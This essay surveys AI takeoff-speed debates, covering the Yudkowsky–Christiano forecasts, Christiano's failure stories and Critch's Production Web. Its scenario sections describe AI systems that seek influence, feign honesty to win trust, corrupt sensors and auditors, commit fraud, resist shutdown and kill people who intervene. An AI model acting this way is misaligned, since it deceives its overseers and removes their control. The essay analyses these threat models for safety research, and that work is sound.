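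Revenue would have been a natural measure of whether a technology had advanced suddenly. But because of regulation, Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to produce a hugely profitable AI without warning, even if they could produce one that ended the world that way. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe, which he considered very likely. Yudkowsky agreed that growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of what Christiano predicted, but he could win the bet only when the world ended.

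Looking at past progress did not settle their disagreement either. On 20 and 21 September (transcribed in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), they discussed the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a top professional in 2016. Christiano measured progress in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it had made 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in about five. Some of this gain came from using more computing power during play, and the rating method probably exaggerated the gap. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the trend, then raised his best guess to about ten.

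The jump in computer Go was large, but Christiano said it fitted his view, since hardly anyone had invested in the field before DeepMind did. Yudkowsky took it as an example of what could happen with AGI. Other companies were spending billions on better software at the time, but none had a medium-sized team with comparable computing power building a system like AlphaGo. They agreed on most of the facts about Go but disagreed about whether the last stretch of research before AGI would be as neglected as Go had been.

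They also disagreed about which technologies to compare AI to. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, cars, aeroplanes and solar panels, and accused Yudkowsky of expecting it to develop like nuclear weapons. He considered nuclear weapons an extreme case, and even those took the Manhattan Project years and tens of billions of dollars to develop. Yudkowsky suggested that a suitable graph, such as one of destruction per dollar spent across the whole industry, could make the atomic bomb look like ordinary progress too.

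In November Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million, although MuZero seemed to have reached higher scores. At face value, this might have been a gain in data efficiency of up to 2,000 times. The writer Gwern estimated that the real gain was about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous steps had been gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was ordinary. Soon afterwards DeepMind published similar results, which made it seem less likely that outsiders had overtaken a leading laboratory.

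Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won a "Bayes point", meaning the episode was some evidence for Christiano's view. He added that one case should not count for much because, even if progress is jerky, almost all of it looks slow. Christiano's view would then gain a little support in most weeks, and Yudkowsky's would make up the difference once every year or two.

Three weeks before this concession, Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked Yudkowsky how big a jump he had in mind. Yudkowsky was drafting a scenario in which Google's researchers publish a method that looks like only a 20 percent improvement. Somebody adapts it to another system, which can then accumulate knowledge as it runs. This had not worked at all before, but nothing unusual would have appeared on a graph of training efficiency.

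Readers of the September transcript had a similar argument about GPT-3. Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-3's score for predicting text was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that nobody had used the trend to predict what the model could do, such as learning a new task from a few examples. Barnett expected most measures of particular skills to improve fairly smoothly too. If Gwern is right, researchers could forecast the trend correctly and still not know when a system will become dangerous.

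Some of the difficulty was personal. In the 2022 discussion that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* series, Christiano attributed the contrast between himself and Yudkowsky to moderate differences in how they think and a large difference in how they communicate.

### The Olympiad forecasts

In the comments on their discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one clear disagreement, about how likely it was that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary school students try to solve six very hard problems. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more. He suspected that automated theorem proving could advance quickly if more people worked on it. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were giving about an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 under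 the rules of a formal challenge.

Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at less than 4 percent. He raised it to 8 percent after checking past papers and finding that four complete solutions had been enough for gold in more years than he remembered. Both men ignored the challenge's requirement that the AI be open-source. They made public forecasts, although people call this a wager.

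In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so a neutral observer should at least double the odds they give to Yudkowsky's forecasting over Christiano's on this question. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have lowered those odds by only about a tenth.

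The result is better evidence about how soon AI would be good at mathematics than about whether it would improve in jumps. DeepMind's systems had come within a point of a gold medal in 2024, so the last step was small. Christiano had guessed that an AI good enough for gold would have only about a 20 percent chance of solving all six problems. He thought Yudkowsky might say 50 percent, because Yudkowsky expected AI to pass quickly through the human range. The winning systems solved five. Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive economic impact, so losing the forecast did not require him to stop expecting a slow takeoff.

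Newer measurements don't settle the argument either. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. This looks like one acceleration followed by steady progress. AI also seems to be contributing to its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a larger share of the work doesn't necessarily mean that research has sped up by as much.

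Christiano expected steady progress and growing automation of research. Yudkowsky would have preferred to see neither, but he never ruled out smooth graphs before a threshold. Christiano's definition of slow takeoff also depends on world output, which an index of test scores does not measure.

### Two people who feared misaligned AI

During the September session with Cotra, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether he worried more about AI than about bioengineering. Christiano said he did, first because alignment is a problem "unrelated to takeoff speed". He argued that wiping out humanity with an engineered organism would take someone who wanted to do it and was reasonably competent, and that the attempt could fail in countless ways. Building AI creates new competitors with different goals, which he thought would end badly without a deliberate effort to prevent it. He then called the danger "nearly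 totally orthogonal to takeoff speed".

Christiano took the same position in a reply to a reader of the November transcript. The reader had objected that economic history was the wrong place to look for the dangers of AI. If physicists had thought a particle collider might create a black hole, the reader argued, nobody would have reassured them by pointing out how little of the world's income the collider cost. Christiano answered that he was predicting continuous growth in AI performance, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually".

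Yudkowsky thought much of the threat was that AI "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". Speed is part of this description, but he repeatedly imagined slow takeoffs that also ended in catastrophe. In one example, someone uses a fairly crude AI on Twitter to persuade voters to open their borders and allow more housing. World output doubles over four years before anyone builds real AGI. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, and Yudkowsky said everyone still dies. He said the same about a world in which dozens of companies reach AGI through many small, widely shared improvements.

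A reader complained that Yudkowsky was mixing up two questions, how fast AI would progress and whether it would cause extinction. The complaint is fair within the takeoff debate, because "everyone still dies" doesn't count against Christiano's forecast. But the remark is good evidence about what Yudkowsky's views depend on. He granted Christiano's forecast for the sake of argument, and still reached the same conclusion and expected the same kind of catastrophe.

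Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting misalignment come mostly from other sessions. According to MIRI, he told Ngo that people would need a very powerful AI to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. Such an AI would have to search through possible futures for plans that succeed, and he considers that kind of search very dangerous by default. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compared the AI's plans to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, and is only useful if it can refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. Attempts to shut the AI down or change its goal are like added fog and mirrors, but its makers need it not to correct for them. Yudkowsky and Shah discussed why good behaviour might carry over to new situations less readily than ability does.

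Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's idea of a plan-searching AI was much use for predictions. He hoped that people could train AI on limited tasks, with human feedback, and that fairly narrow systems would surpass humans in many types of scientific research. The two disagreed about how AI systems think and how to train them. Neither argument implies a particular length of takeoff, although Ngo's hopes would be easier to test if narrow systems existed for some years first.

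Competition is part of Yudkowsky's account. He thought that if one group noticed the danger and stopped, another would go ahead, and he did not expect governments to handle AI competently. But in his account, an AI that nobody managed to align is still the direct cause of death. Christiano also saw misalignment as the main danger, though his stories of failure involve the whole economy more than a single laboratory.

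The best-known debate about takeoff was therefore between two technical pessimists. This refutes the version of the common explanation that equates expecting a slow takeoff with expecting institutions to be the main source of danger. It is only weak evidence about the statistical version, because MIRI invited people who already worked on alignment or on forecasting AI, and structural pessimists are probably rarer in that group.

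### What the other forecast would change

Speed did matter to both men's views on what to do. Christiano told Yudkowsky that fast takeoffs are a big reason preparing in advance is more useful. If Christiano came to share Yudkowsky's forecast, he would presumably want more of the alignment work finished before powerful systems exist, though the danger itself would be the same.

Yudkowsky saw much less to gain from a slow takeoff than Christiano did. He expected that a weaker AI would start avoiding actions its operators had marked as bad before a later one learned to hide its plans well. Most operators would be pleased. A few might recognise a warning, stop, and try to align the system, but he thought they would fail and somebody else would carry on. He also recommended research that he thought would help in a variety of scenarios, rather than only at a particular takeoff speed. MIRI lists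 his recommendations as including building the capacity for large alignment experiments behind closed doors and finding exceptional researchers with new ideas.

They came closest to discussing the practical difference between their views while looking for a bet. Yudkowsky said that in some sad scenarios there would be a tiny benefit if, six months before the end, Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky had been right. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure what he would do with them, but he might have worked something out by then.

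One reader of the September transcript warned against assuming that a smooth takeoff would be easier to survive. A group planning to step in at the critical moment of a sudden takeoff can at least assume that the world will look much as it does now. In a gradual takeoff, surprising events may make the plan unworkable before anyone can carry it out, and simpler AI systems might kill everyone first.

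## Why do researchers who expect slow takeoff still put technical alignment first?

Before he debated Yudkowsky, Christiano published two accounts of how a slow takeoff could end in catastrophe. In both, AI spreads through the economy over several years, and companies and states compete to use it. Christiano worries mainly that the AI systems will be trying to do the wrong things, even though the common explanation implies that someone who expects this kind of future should worry mainly about institutions.

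In an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano guessed that it would take about three years, and probably between one and five, to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human work obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking a month. Christiano's estimate starts from the cost of getting AI to do a given task, which halves roughly every year. Halving that cost matters little while AI does little of the world's work, but once AI systems can replace researchers and labourers, it is more like doubling the workforce.

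### Getting what people can measure

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is about measurement. Machine learning finds whatever strategies score well, so it is best at goals that people can score quickly. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Institutions already favor what they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to make this much worse.

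At first the measures work well enough. Companies use AI to raise profits, mostly by giving customers what they want, and police forces use it to reduce complaints. Later, manipulating customers and capturing regulators becomes the most effective way to raise profits, and suppressing complaints becomes the most effective way to reduce them. Investors grow richer on paper, but their advisers mislead them into believing that their money is changing the world.

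People notice some of these problems and respond by choosing better measures or banning particular abuses. This works until the economy becomes too complicated for them to see what a better measure would be. They then give that job to AI as well, and that AI is also pursuing something easy to measure. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while and what the machines do looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Human intentions gradually stop having much effect on where society goes.

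### Systems that want influence

The second part of *What failure looks like* ends more violently. Developers train AI by searching through a huge number of possible systems and keeping those that perform well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because doing a good job gets it more influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, though he did not know how often. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to pretend to have it.

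Testing may not remove them, because if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest is the best way for a system to gain it. There will be some failures, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting on the larger danger.

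Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have less to gain by behaving well. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems fail and the disruption makes others fail too. The collapse may also happen without a visible disaster. For example, an automated army might ignore a general's order, and whatever the general sends to restore control might ignore orders too.

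In this scenario, a slow takeoff ends in a sudden loss of control, so years of gradual progress in ability do not guarantee that the harm will be gradual. The scenario resembles Yudkowsky's threshold, at which an AI that has behaved well becomes sure it can hide its plans, except that here the systems already run much of the economy.

Christiano also wrote that a faster takeoff would make both problems worse, but that he is "scared even if we have several years". If takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the familiar picture of one powerful system taking its makers by surprise. He thought the basic problems would be the same but would happen inside one laboratory. This is good evidence about the causal version of the common explanation, because he considered different speeds and gave the same cause for each.

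### Why the warnings do not help enough

A slow takeoff is supposed to give people time to learn from mistakes. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines a society that learns from its mistakes but still loses control. The story assumes that society learns more competently than he expects, and that alignment is somewhat harder than he expects.

AI starts by running factories, warehouses and construction, and then designs robots, weapons and new AI. People soon can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge AI by its results. Investors check whether their accounts are growing, and generals check whether their cities survive in war games.

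The early failures are easy to see. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory conspires with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city because the drones can corrupt the city's outgoing messages to make everything look fine.

Each of these has a straightforward fix. If investigators later discover a fraud, the developers penalise the AI for it in training. They add satellites and cameras so that no single corrupted channel can hide a disaster, and they audit the auditors. The frauds stop, because things now have to look good for longer and are harder to fake. But the AI has learned to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as a problem, which is different from learning to want what people want.

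The fixes work as long as people understand what the sensors are watching. Later, machines build and maintain the sensors too. People train other AI systems as auditors, but an auditor trained to look for frightening possibilities can always find one. Sceptical auditors therefore always report a danger, which they can't demonstrate in terms people would understand. Less sceptical auditors always report that all is well, so people can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Finally, the machines take over the cameras and data centres, stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and permanently replace the incoming data with good news.

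For some of this time people could still shut everything down. They don't, because a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and because people have beautiful new homes and better health and education than ever.

A reader of a later post by Christiano doubted that companies could get so far without solving alignment, since nobody could sell a smart power grid that kept doing unsafe things. But in Christiano's story, the grid would do nothing unsafe that anyone could detect. The story rests on a weaker assumption, that during years of enormous investment nobody finds a way to build AI that is equally useful and honest about what it is doing. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would be this hard, but he didn't consider it the most likely case. He expected a better outcome than the story's, mainly because he thought people would have what feels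 like a long time to work on such problems and would make much more progress than they do in the story.

The story assumes roughly three years between a world that is "kind of weird" and one that has changed beyond recognition. Christiano said a much faster takeoff would be much scarier, and a much slower one significantly less scary because people would have time to solve these problems. He also doubted that society would be so competent, and thought it likely that AI would commit enough fraud and theft early on to collapse the institutions meant to correct it.

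### Why he blames alignment when competition drives adoption

Competition plays such a large role in these stories that a structural pessimist could have written them. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview from his time at OpenAI, Christiano said that competitive pressure was, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem". But he added that without competition, many people would still deploy AI as soon as it was practical, because they want to be richer next year. He guessed that the problem might then be a third as large.

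The connection is the alignment tax that Byrnes described. As long as AI that reliably tries to do what people want is less effective than the alternative, competition pushes developers towards the alternative. They could escape this pressure if everyone agreed to use the safer, less effective AI, or if researchers found a way to make safe AI just as effective. In the second case, companies could compete as hard as they liked without a reason to choose misaligned systems.

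Christiano has said that every machine in the 2021 story is misaligned. The financial adviser can predict that its client will be furious about the Ponzi scheme but goes ahead anyway. The machines maintaining the sensors leave security holes that no human wanted. Aligned watchdogs would explain the danger honestly and suggest how to respond. Changing what each machine is trying to do would prevent the trouble, because it does not come from well-meaning machines getting in each other's way.

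Christiano accepts that people could have avoided the disaster in other ways, such as by making deals in advance or having a sufficiently competent world government. The catastrophe happens only if machines are misaligned and people fail to stop using them, so which of these he calls the cause is partly a matter of emphasis. Critch, who wrote a very similar story shortly before, emphasises coordination. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the story looks structural, because a more careful engineer at one company would hardly change the outcome. But Christiano still counts as a technical pessimist, since he thinks catastrophe would come from AI systems whose goals differ from their users' goals.

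### What he shares with Yudkowsky

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano listed 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement. They agree about much of the danger. Christiano thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, possibly in something like a coup that leaves almost no chance to resist. He considers this much more likely than people destroying themselves with other technologies. He thinks it would take less than a year to get from AI that only does research to AI that controls armed robots everywhere. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world in years rather than decades, with "a real chance that it's months".

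Christiano is also pessimistic about institutions. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. Preventing people from building dangerous AI would require international coordination that often fails even when the stakes are obvious. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge, and the response to COVID made him less confident that it would. He accepts these common reasons for structural pessimism but still thinks the machines' goals are the main danger.

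Several of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky restate his case for gradual progress from their 2021 debate. He adds that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He finds Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than Yudkowsky's forecasts of takeoff speed, which fits Kulveit's suggestion that continuity is the deeper disagreement.

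These differences make Christiano more hopeful than Yudkowsky, because he thinks people can learn a lot from experiments with weaker systems and use those systems as research assistants. He also thinks nobody knows how hard alignment is, because society has spent so little effort on it. A reader of their 2021 debates found it hard to see why the takeoff disagreement mattered, since the two seemed to agree on how careful AI companies and alignment researchers should be.

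### The other half of the danger

In 2023 Christiano published probabilities that separate AI takeover from other ways of ruining the future. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete:

| How the future goes wrong | Probability |
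|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover happens later | 7% |
| Most people die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points. The last 15 cover outcomes such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people "driving ourselves crazy". Christiano had described one such danger to Filan. If AI does most of the thinking, it may change what people value, and people who have changed for the worse will be content with the result. As with alignment, there may be no second try, because nobody will be left outside the process to notice the mistake.

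Christiano's pessimism is therefore less purely technical than his stories suggest. But the dangers he adds do not fit the common explanation either. If that explanation were right, people would worry less about wars and bad institutions as they came to expect a faster takeoff. Christiano connects the dangers he adds with a period of very rapid technological change, so a faster takeoff would presumably make them worse.

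These numbers are rough. Christiano wrote that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent another. They account for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. He put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at about 50 percent without those efforts, compared with 15 percent in the table.

He may have come to expect a faster takeoff over these years. According to Futurism's *AI Caramba*, he said on a podcast in 2023 that he imagined "something more like a year's transition" from AI that is a big deal to accelerating change and beyond. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. In 2021 he had told Filan that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. If he did come to expect a faster takeoff, that seems to have had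 little effect on his estimate of the danger from misalignment. This is weak evidence, though, because the two takeoff forecasts use different milestones and the two danger estimates measure different things.

### Working on the less likely case

Working on technical alignment does not show what a researcher fears most. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a reason to do this work in case takeoff is fast, even if a slow one is more likely.

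In a slow takeoff, they argue, the danger becomes widely known while there is still time to act. Society might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as before, and researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. In a fast takeoff, people can rely only on the safety work they did beforehand. An extra year of research today is therefore a much larger share of the total if takeoff is fast than if it is slow.

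A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a researcher sees a 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff. Suppose also that a slow one would bring a hundred times as much safety work, and that this would make an extra year of research worth a hundredth as much. The expected value of that year is then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the fast case and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 from the slow one. The researcher should therefore prepare for a fast takeoff, despite being 90 percent sure that takeoff will be slow.

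A reader asked whether this depends on how hard alignment is in each case, since extra work is wasted where success is already certain or hopeless. The reply was that it does, but only modestly, because no existing argument about the difficulty is very robust.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply this reasoning only to direct technical work. Someone choosing a broader strategy should not assume a fast takeoff, because the strategy may affect how likely one is. Their example is AI modelled on the brain, which safety researchers had argued against because its workings would be hard to understand. That same difficulty might make such an AI worse at improving itself, and so make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore suggest that people should perhaps prefer it.

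By this reasoning, a structural pessimist who expects a slow takeoff could spend a whole career on alignment as insurance against a fast one. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* gives some support to this choice. He says there that advance alignment work may be particularly valuable only if takeoff is much faster than in the story or society responds much worse.

### A diagnosis or a choice of work?

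Christiano works on alignment partly because he thinks extra effort goes further there. He told 80,000 Hours that the largest uncertainty about the outcome is how hard the problem is. The second largest is how people behave, including how much they invest and whether they can reach agreements. He thought people's behavior mattered more than any technical research done in advance, but that increasing this research by 10 percent would be "incredibly cheap", while a similar change in behavior would be an enormous project.

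AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* includes his rough estimate of what one more researcher could achieve. If misalignment reduces the future's expected value by 10 percent, and understanding the problem properly would cut that loss to 5 percent, the gain is 5 percentage points. Few people work on the problem, so one more person might contribute a thousandth of this gain, or 1 part in 20,000 of the value of the future. A structural pessimist could accept this calculation and also choose to work on alignment.

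Readers of Christiano's 2023 probabilities discussed the same distinction. One noted that he rated the risk of people "going crazy" about as high as the risk of takeover, although far fewer people work on it, and suggested that working on it might be a great opportunity. Another replied that this risk was probably much harder to influence because it would come later, when people already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to help them.

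Shah's case for intent alignment is mostly about what to work on. He compared Christiano's 2021 story with Critch's and thought both reasonably described one plausible way to fail. In his view, misalignment and poor coordination each make the story much more plausible, and fixing either one would make it implausible. He guessed that, for technical research, one more person would do more good working on alignment. But he thought this difference was minor for any individual compared with which topic that person found more interesting. We can therefore infer little from his preference for alignment work about where he thinks catastrophe would come from, and if anything he blames both failures.

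Takeoff speed can still strongly affect which work researchers choose. In one online exchange, a participant who found fast takeoff implausible said that if it were plausible at all, it would be by far the most important crux for setting priorities within AI safety. The other participant imagined a company about to release a model much larger than any before it. In this scenario, MIRI warns that the model may be hiding its goals, but the company releases it anyway, arguing that large jumps are unlikely and that nobody has seen a weaker system do this. The first participant thought this scenario quite likely and would probably have made a similar argument from past trends. A belief in gradual progress could therefore affect which systems companies release as well as what researchers work on.

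The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in general terms that AI systems seeking power could cause an existential catastrophe. A reviewer of his report objected in 2021 that the danger depends on either an abrupt takeoff or many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for a long time, because otherwise people would correct the systems as they went along. Christiano's second kind of failure, with influence-seeking systems throughout the economy, fits the second condition. If the reviewer is right, technical pessimists who expect a slow takeoff, unlike those who expect a fast one, need to explain why so many systems would keep up the deception for years.

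Christiano's stories are a counterexample to the claim that people who expect a slow takeoff think the danger lies in institutions, because the stories describe what he thinks would go wrong, not just what he chose to study. Byrnes's answer to Addison is another counterexample, since Byrnes thinks a slow takeoff may still be too short to solve alignment and get every developer to use the solution. Shah's preference, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument, and the fact that many researchers who expect a slow takeoff work on alignment are all compatible with the common explanation.

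## Why did Critch and Christiano read the same slow-takeoff story differently?

Andrew Critch published his story of a slow takeoff on 31 March 2021, a week before Christiano published his own, about fraud and corrupted sensors. In both, companies hand more and more work to AI because their rivals do, people get richer for a while, and by the time they want to stop, they can't. Critch mainly blames the failure of companies and governments to agree to hold back, while Christiano mainly blames the machines' goals. They argued at length in the comments on Critch's story. Their exchange tests whether takeoff speed explains the disagreement better than a comparison of two people's forecasts does, because both men were discussing the same takeoff.

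Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI and knew the technical case for pessimism well. He also listed race dynamics between companies and nations among his research interests.

### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagines that researchers publish a new method for combining language skills with planning. Technology companies sell "management assistants" based on it, which analyze a firm's cash flow and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can do almost all of their work, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind.

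The most automated firms make deals faster than the others, so they trade more with each other. Firms in materials, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who get generous retirement packages.

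Goods become very cheap. Banks are too slow for the automated firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they used to audit. A case under American competition law mostly depends on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers seem to be doing very well, so nobody can make a case against the firms. Even their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. When everyone finally agrees that something is wrong, nobody can shut the factories down, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people can no longer survive.

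Critch then changes who does what in the story, but it ends the same way each time. In a second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how the firms' spending benefits society. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

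### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, a pattern that continues no matter which people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one friend from going along.

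In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Slower firms lose business to faster ones, so work moves to whoever can do it fastest, which is eventually always a machine. Critch argues that we can therefore predict that firms will automate management, even if we don't know which firm will do it first. The same pressure means that aligning or closing down one company may achieve little, because another will take its place.

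Critch says the story also fits the usual explanation, in which many separate agents destroyed humanity and each played a significant part. He compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. The description in terms of agents suggests making sure that every agent strongly objects to human extinction, and the one in terms of competition suggests reducing the pressure to compete. He considers both useful and arguably necessary.

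Critch also asks readers not to focus on takeoff speed. He thinks such processes can arise at any speed, and he adds some fast stories to illustrate this.

One reader, who otherwise admired the post, thought Critch had made the economy too efficient, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to dealing with machines. To show that the process is robust, Critch varies which jobs go first and how banks and governments respond. But in every version, the firms' real objectives are huge, opaque sets of numbers that developers tuned to make businesses productive, and the machines' goals never match their owners'. Christiano and others questioned whether the process would continue if someone had solved alignment, and Critch's variations don't show that it would.

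### Would an aligned company stop serving its owners?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised this objection first. She thought the story described ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants were not pursuing their owners' goals. Critch asked her to name one decision that showed this, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system might have made it.

Christiano asked why a company would try to maximise production if it was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, he argued, but it would then use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked why the AI chief executive of a company heading for disaster wouldn't explain this to the board. He also asked why, if machines can secure electricity for their factories, aligned machines wouldn't put the same effort into securing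 food and oxygen for their owners.

Critch answered with a more detailed story about the board. At first, the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but no board manages to arrange a deal, and Critch notes that competition law is one obstacle. The AI does as the board asks at each step, and the company still drifts away from what the directors value. Critch thinks the root of the problem is the boards' failure to reach a deal.

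Christiano thought this AI was plainly misaligned. If it keeps the directors happy while moving further from what they really want, it is doing what alignment research is meant to prevent. The same is true if it behaves well only when they can check, knowing that what it does the rest of the time will lead to their deaths.

Much depends on what the directors give up when they cancel the meetings. A loyal employee who no longer has to ask for approval may choose the wrong supplier, but would not use up the owner's drinking water. So Critch's account explains a growing number of small mistakes better than the last stage of his story. One commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano might be picturing different meetings. If a small team could do the checks in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned from the start, as Critch believes. If the checks took a large fraction of the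 effort of training the AI, it was badly misaligned all along.

Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even today. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company she owns shares in. An AI that faithfully maximises the share price would do the same. This supports Critch's view by showing how a company can do what its owners formally ask and still harm them. But Christiano could reply that an AI trying to do what the shareholder herself wants would notice that the pollution is harming her.

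### Alignment as a matter of degree

Part of the dispute was about words. Christiano called a system aligned or misaligned, while Critch preferred to ask how aligned it was, because he expected research to raise the degree of alignment without ever making it perfect. He thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, since 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, not 1.

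This calculation depends on two assumptions that Critch doesn't state. Suppose 0.9999 is the chance that one AI system, or one important decision, causes no catastrophe. Raising it to the millionth power gives the chance that none of a million does, but only if failures are independent and a single one is enough to ruin everything. Neither assumption seems justified. Systems trained by the same flawed method may fail together, and if all million were identical and failed only together, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would still be 0.9999. The true figure could be almost anywhere between these extremes. Most failures are also small, and people can correct them before the next one.

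A different reading fits Critch's story better. Suppose 99.99 percent of what people wanted survives each time one system hands work to another. About 90 percent is left after 1,000 handovers, about 37 percent after 10,000, and almost nothing after a million. This only happens if the losses build up in the same direction and nobody corrects them, which might be the case if competition always favoured the same shortcuts.

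Critch considered the opposite possibility, that a nearly aligned system will help correct its remaining faults and become more aligned over time. He doubted that this would work unless the system was already very close to perfect, and that one could say what "close" means without knowing how the system's owner bargains with everyone else. Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he said the machines in the story would still be very poorly aligned, because they know they could do much better for their owners and don't care.

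### Could aligned AI make the deals itself?

Kosoy then restated Critch's argument in a form she found more convincing. Because of the alignment tax, competing companies whose AI can't make deals will gradually give up alignment until there is a catastrophe. AI that is good at cooperating could agree with its rivals to all stay safe. Companies would want such an AI because good deals are profitable, so researchers who worked out how to build it might prevent the catastrophe.

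She objected that people who had aligned their AI could ask it to do this research. Even AIs that were poor at cooperating would have a reason to redesign themselves to cooperate better, if they saw some chance that their rivals would do the same. She therefore thought it plausible that solving alignment would largely solve cooperation too, though she wanted more research before relying on that. Another commenter asked why several AI chief executives wouldn't each warn their boards about the race and propose ways to end it.

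Carl Shulman, who later took part in the MIRI conversations, made the argument about governments. If AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about the coming extermination of humanity, they would warn the leaders of the major powers that the leaders themselves were about to die. Only a handful of governments would have to agree in order to force a slowdown, so a deal would be feasible. Shulman thought their motive would be like the one that has kept them from nuclear war, which is much stronger than the motive to limit climate change. A handful of governments might no longer be enough if AI let small companies and countries match the great powers.

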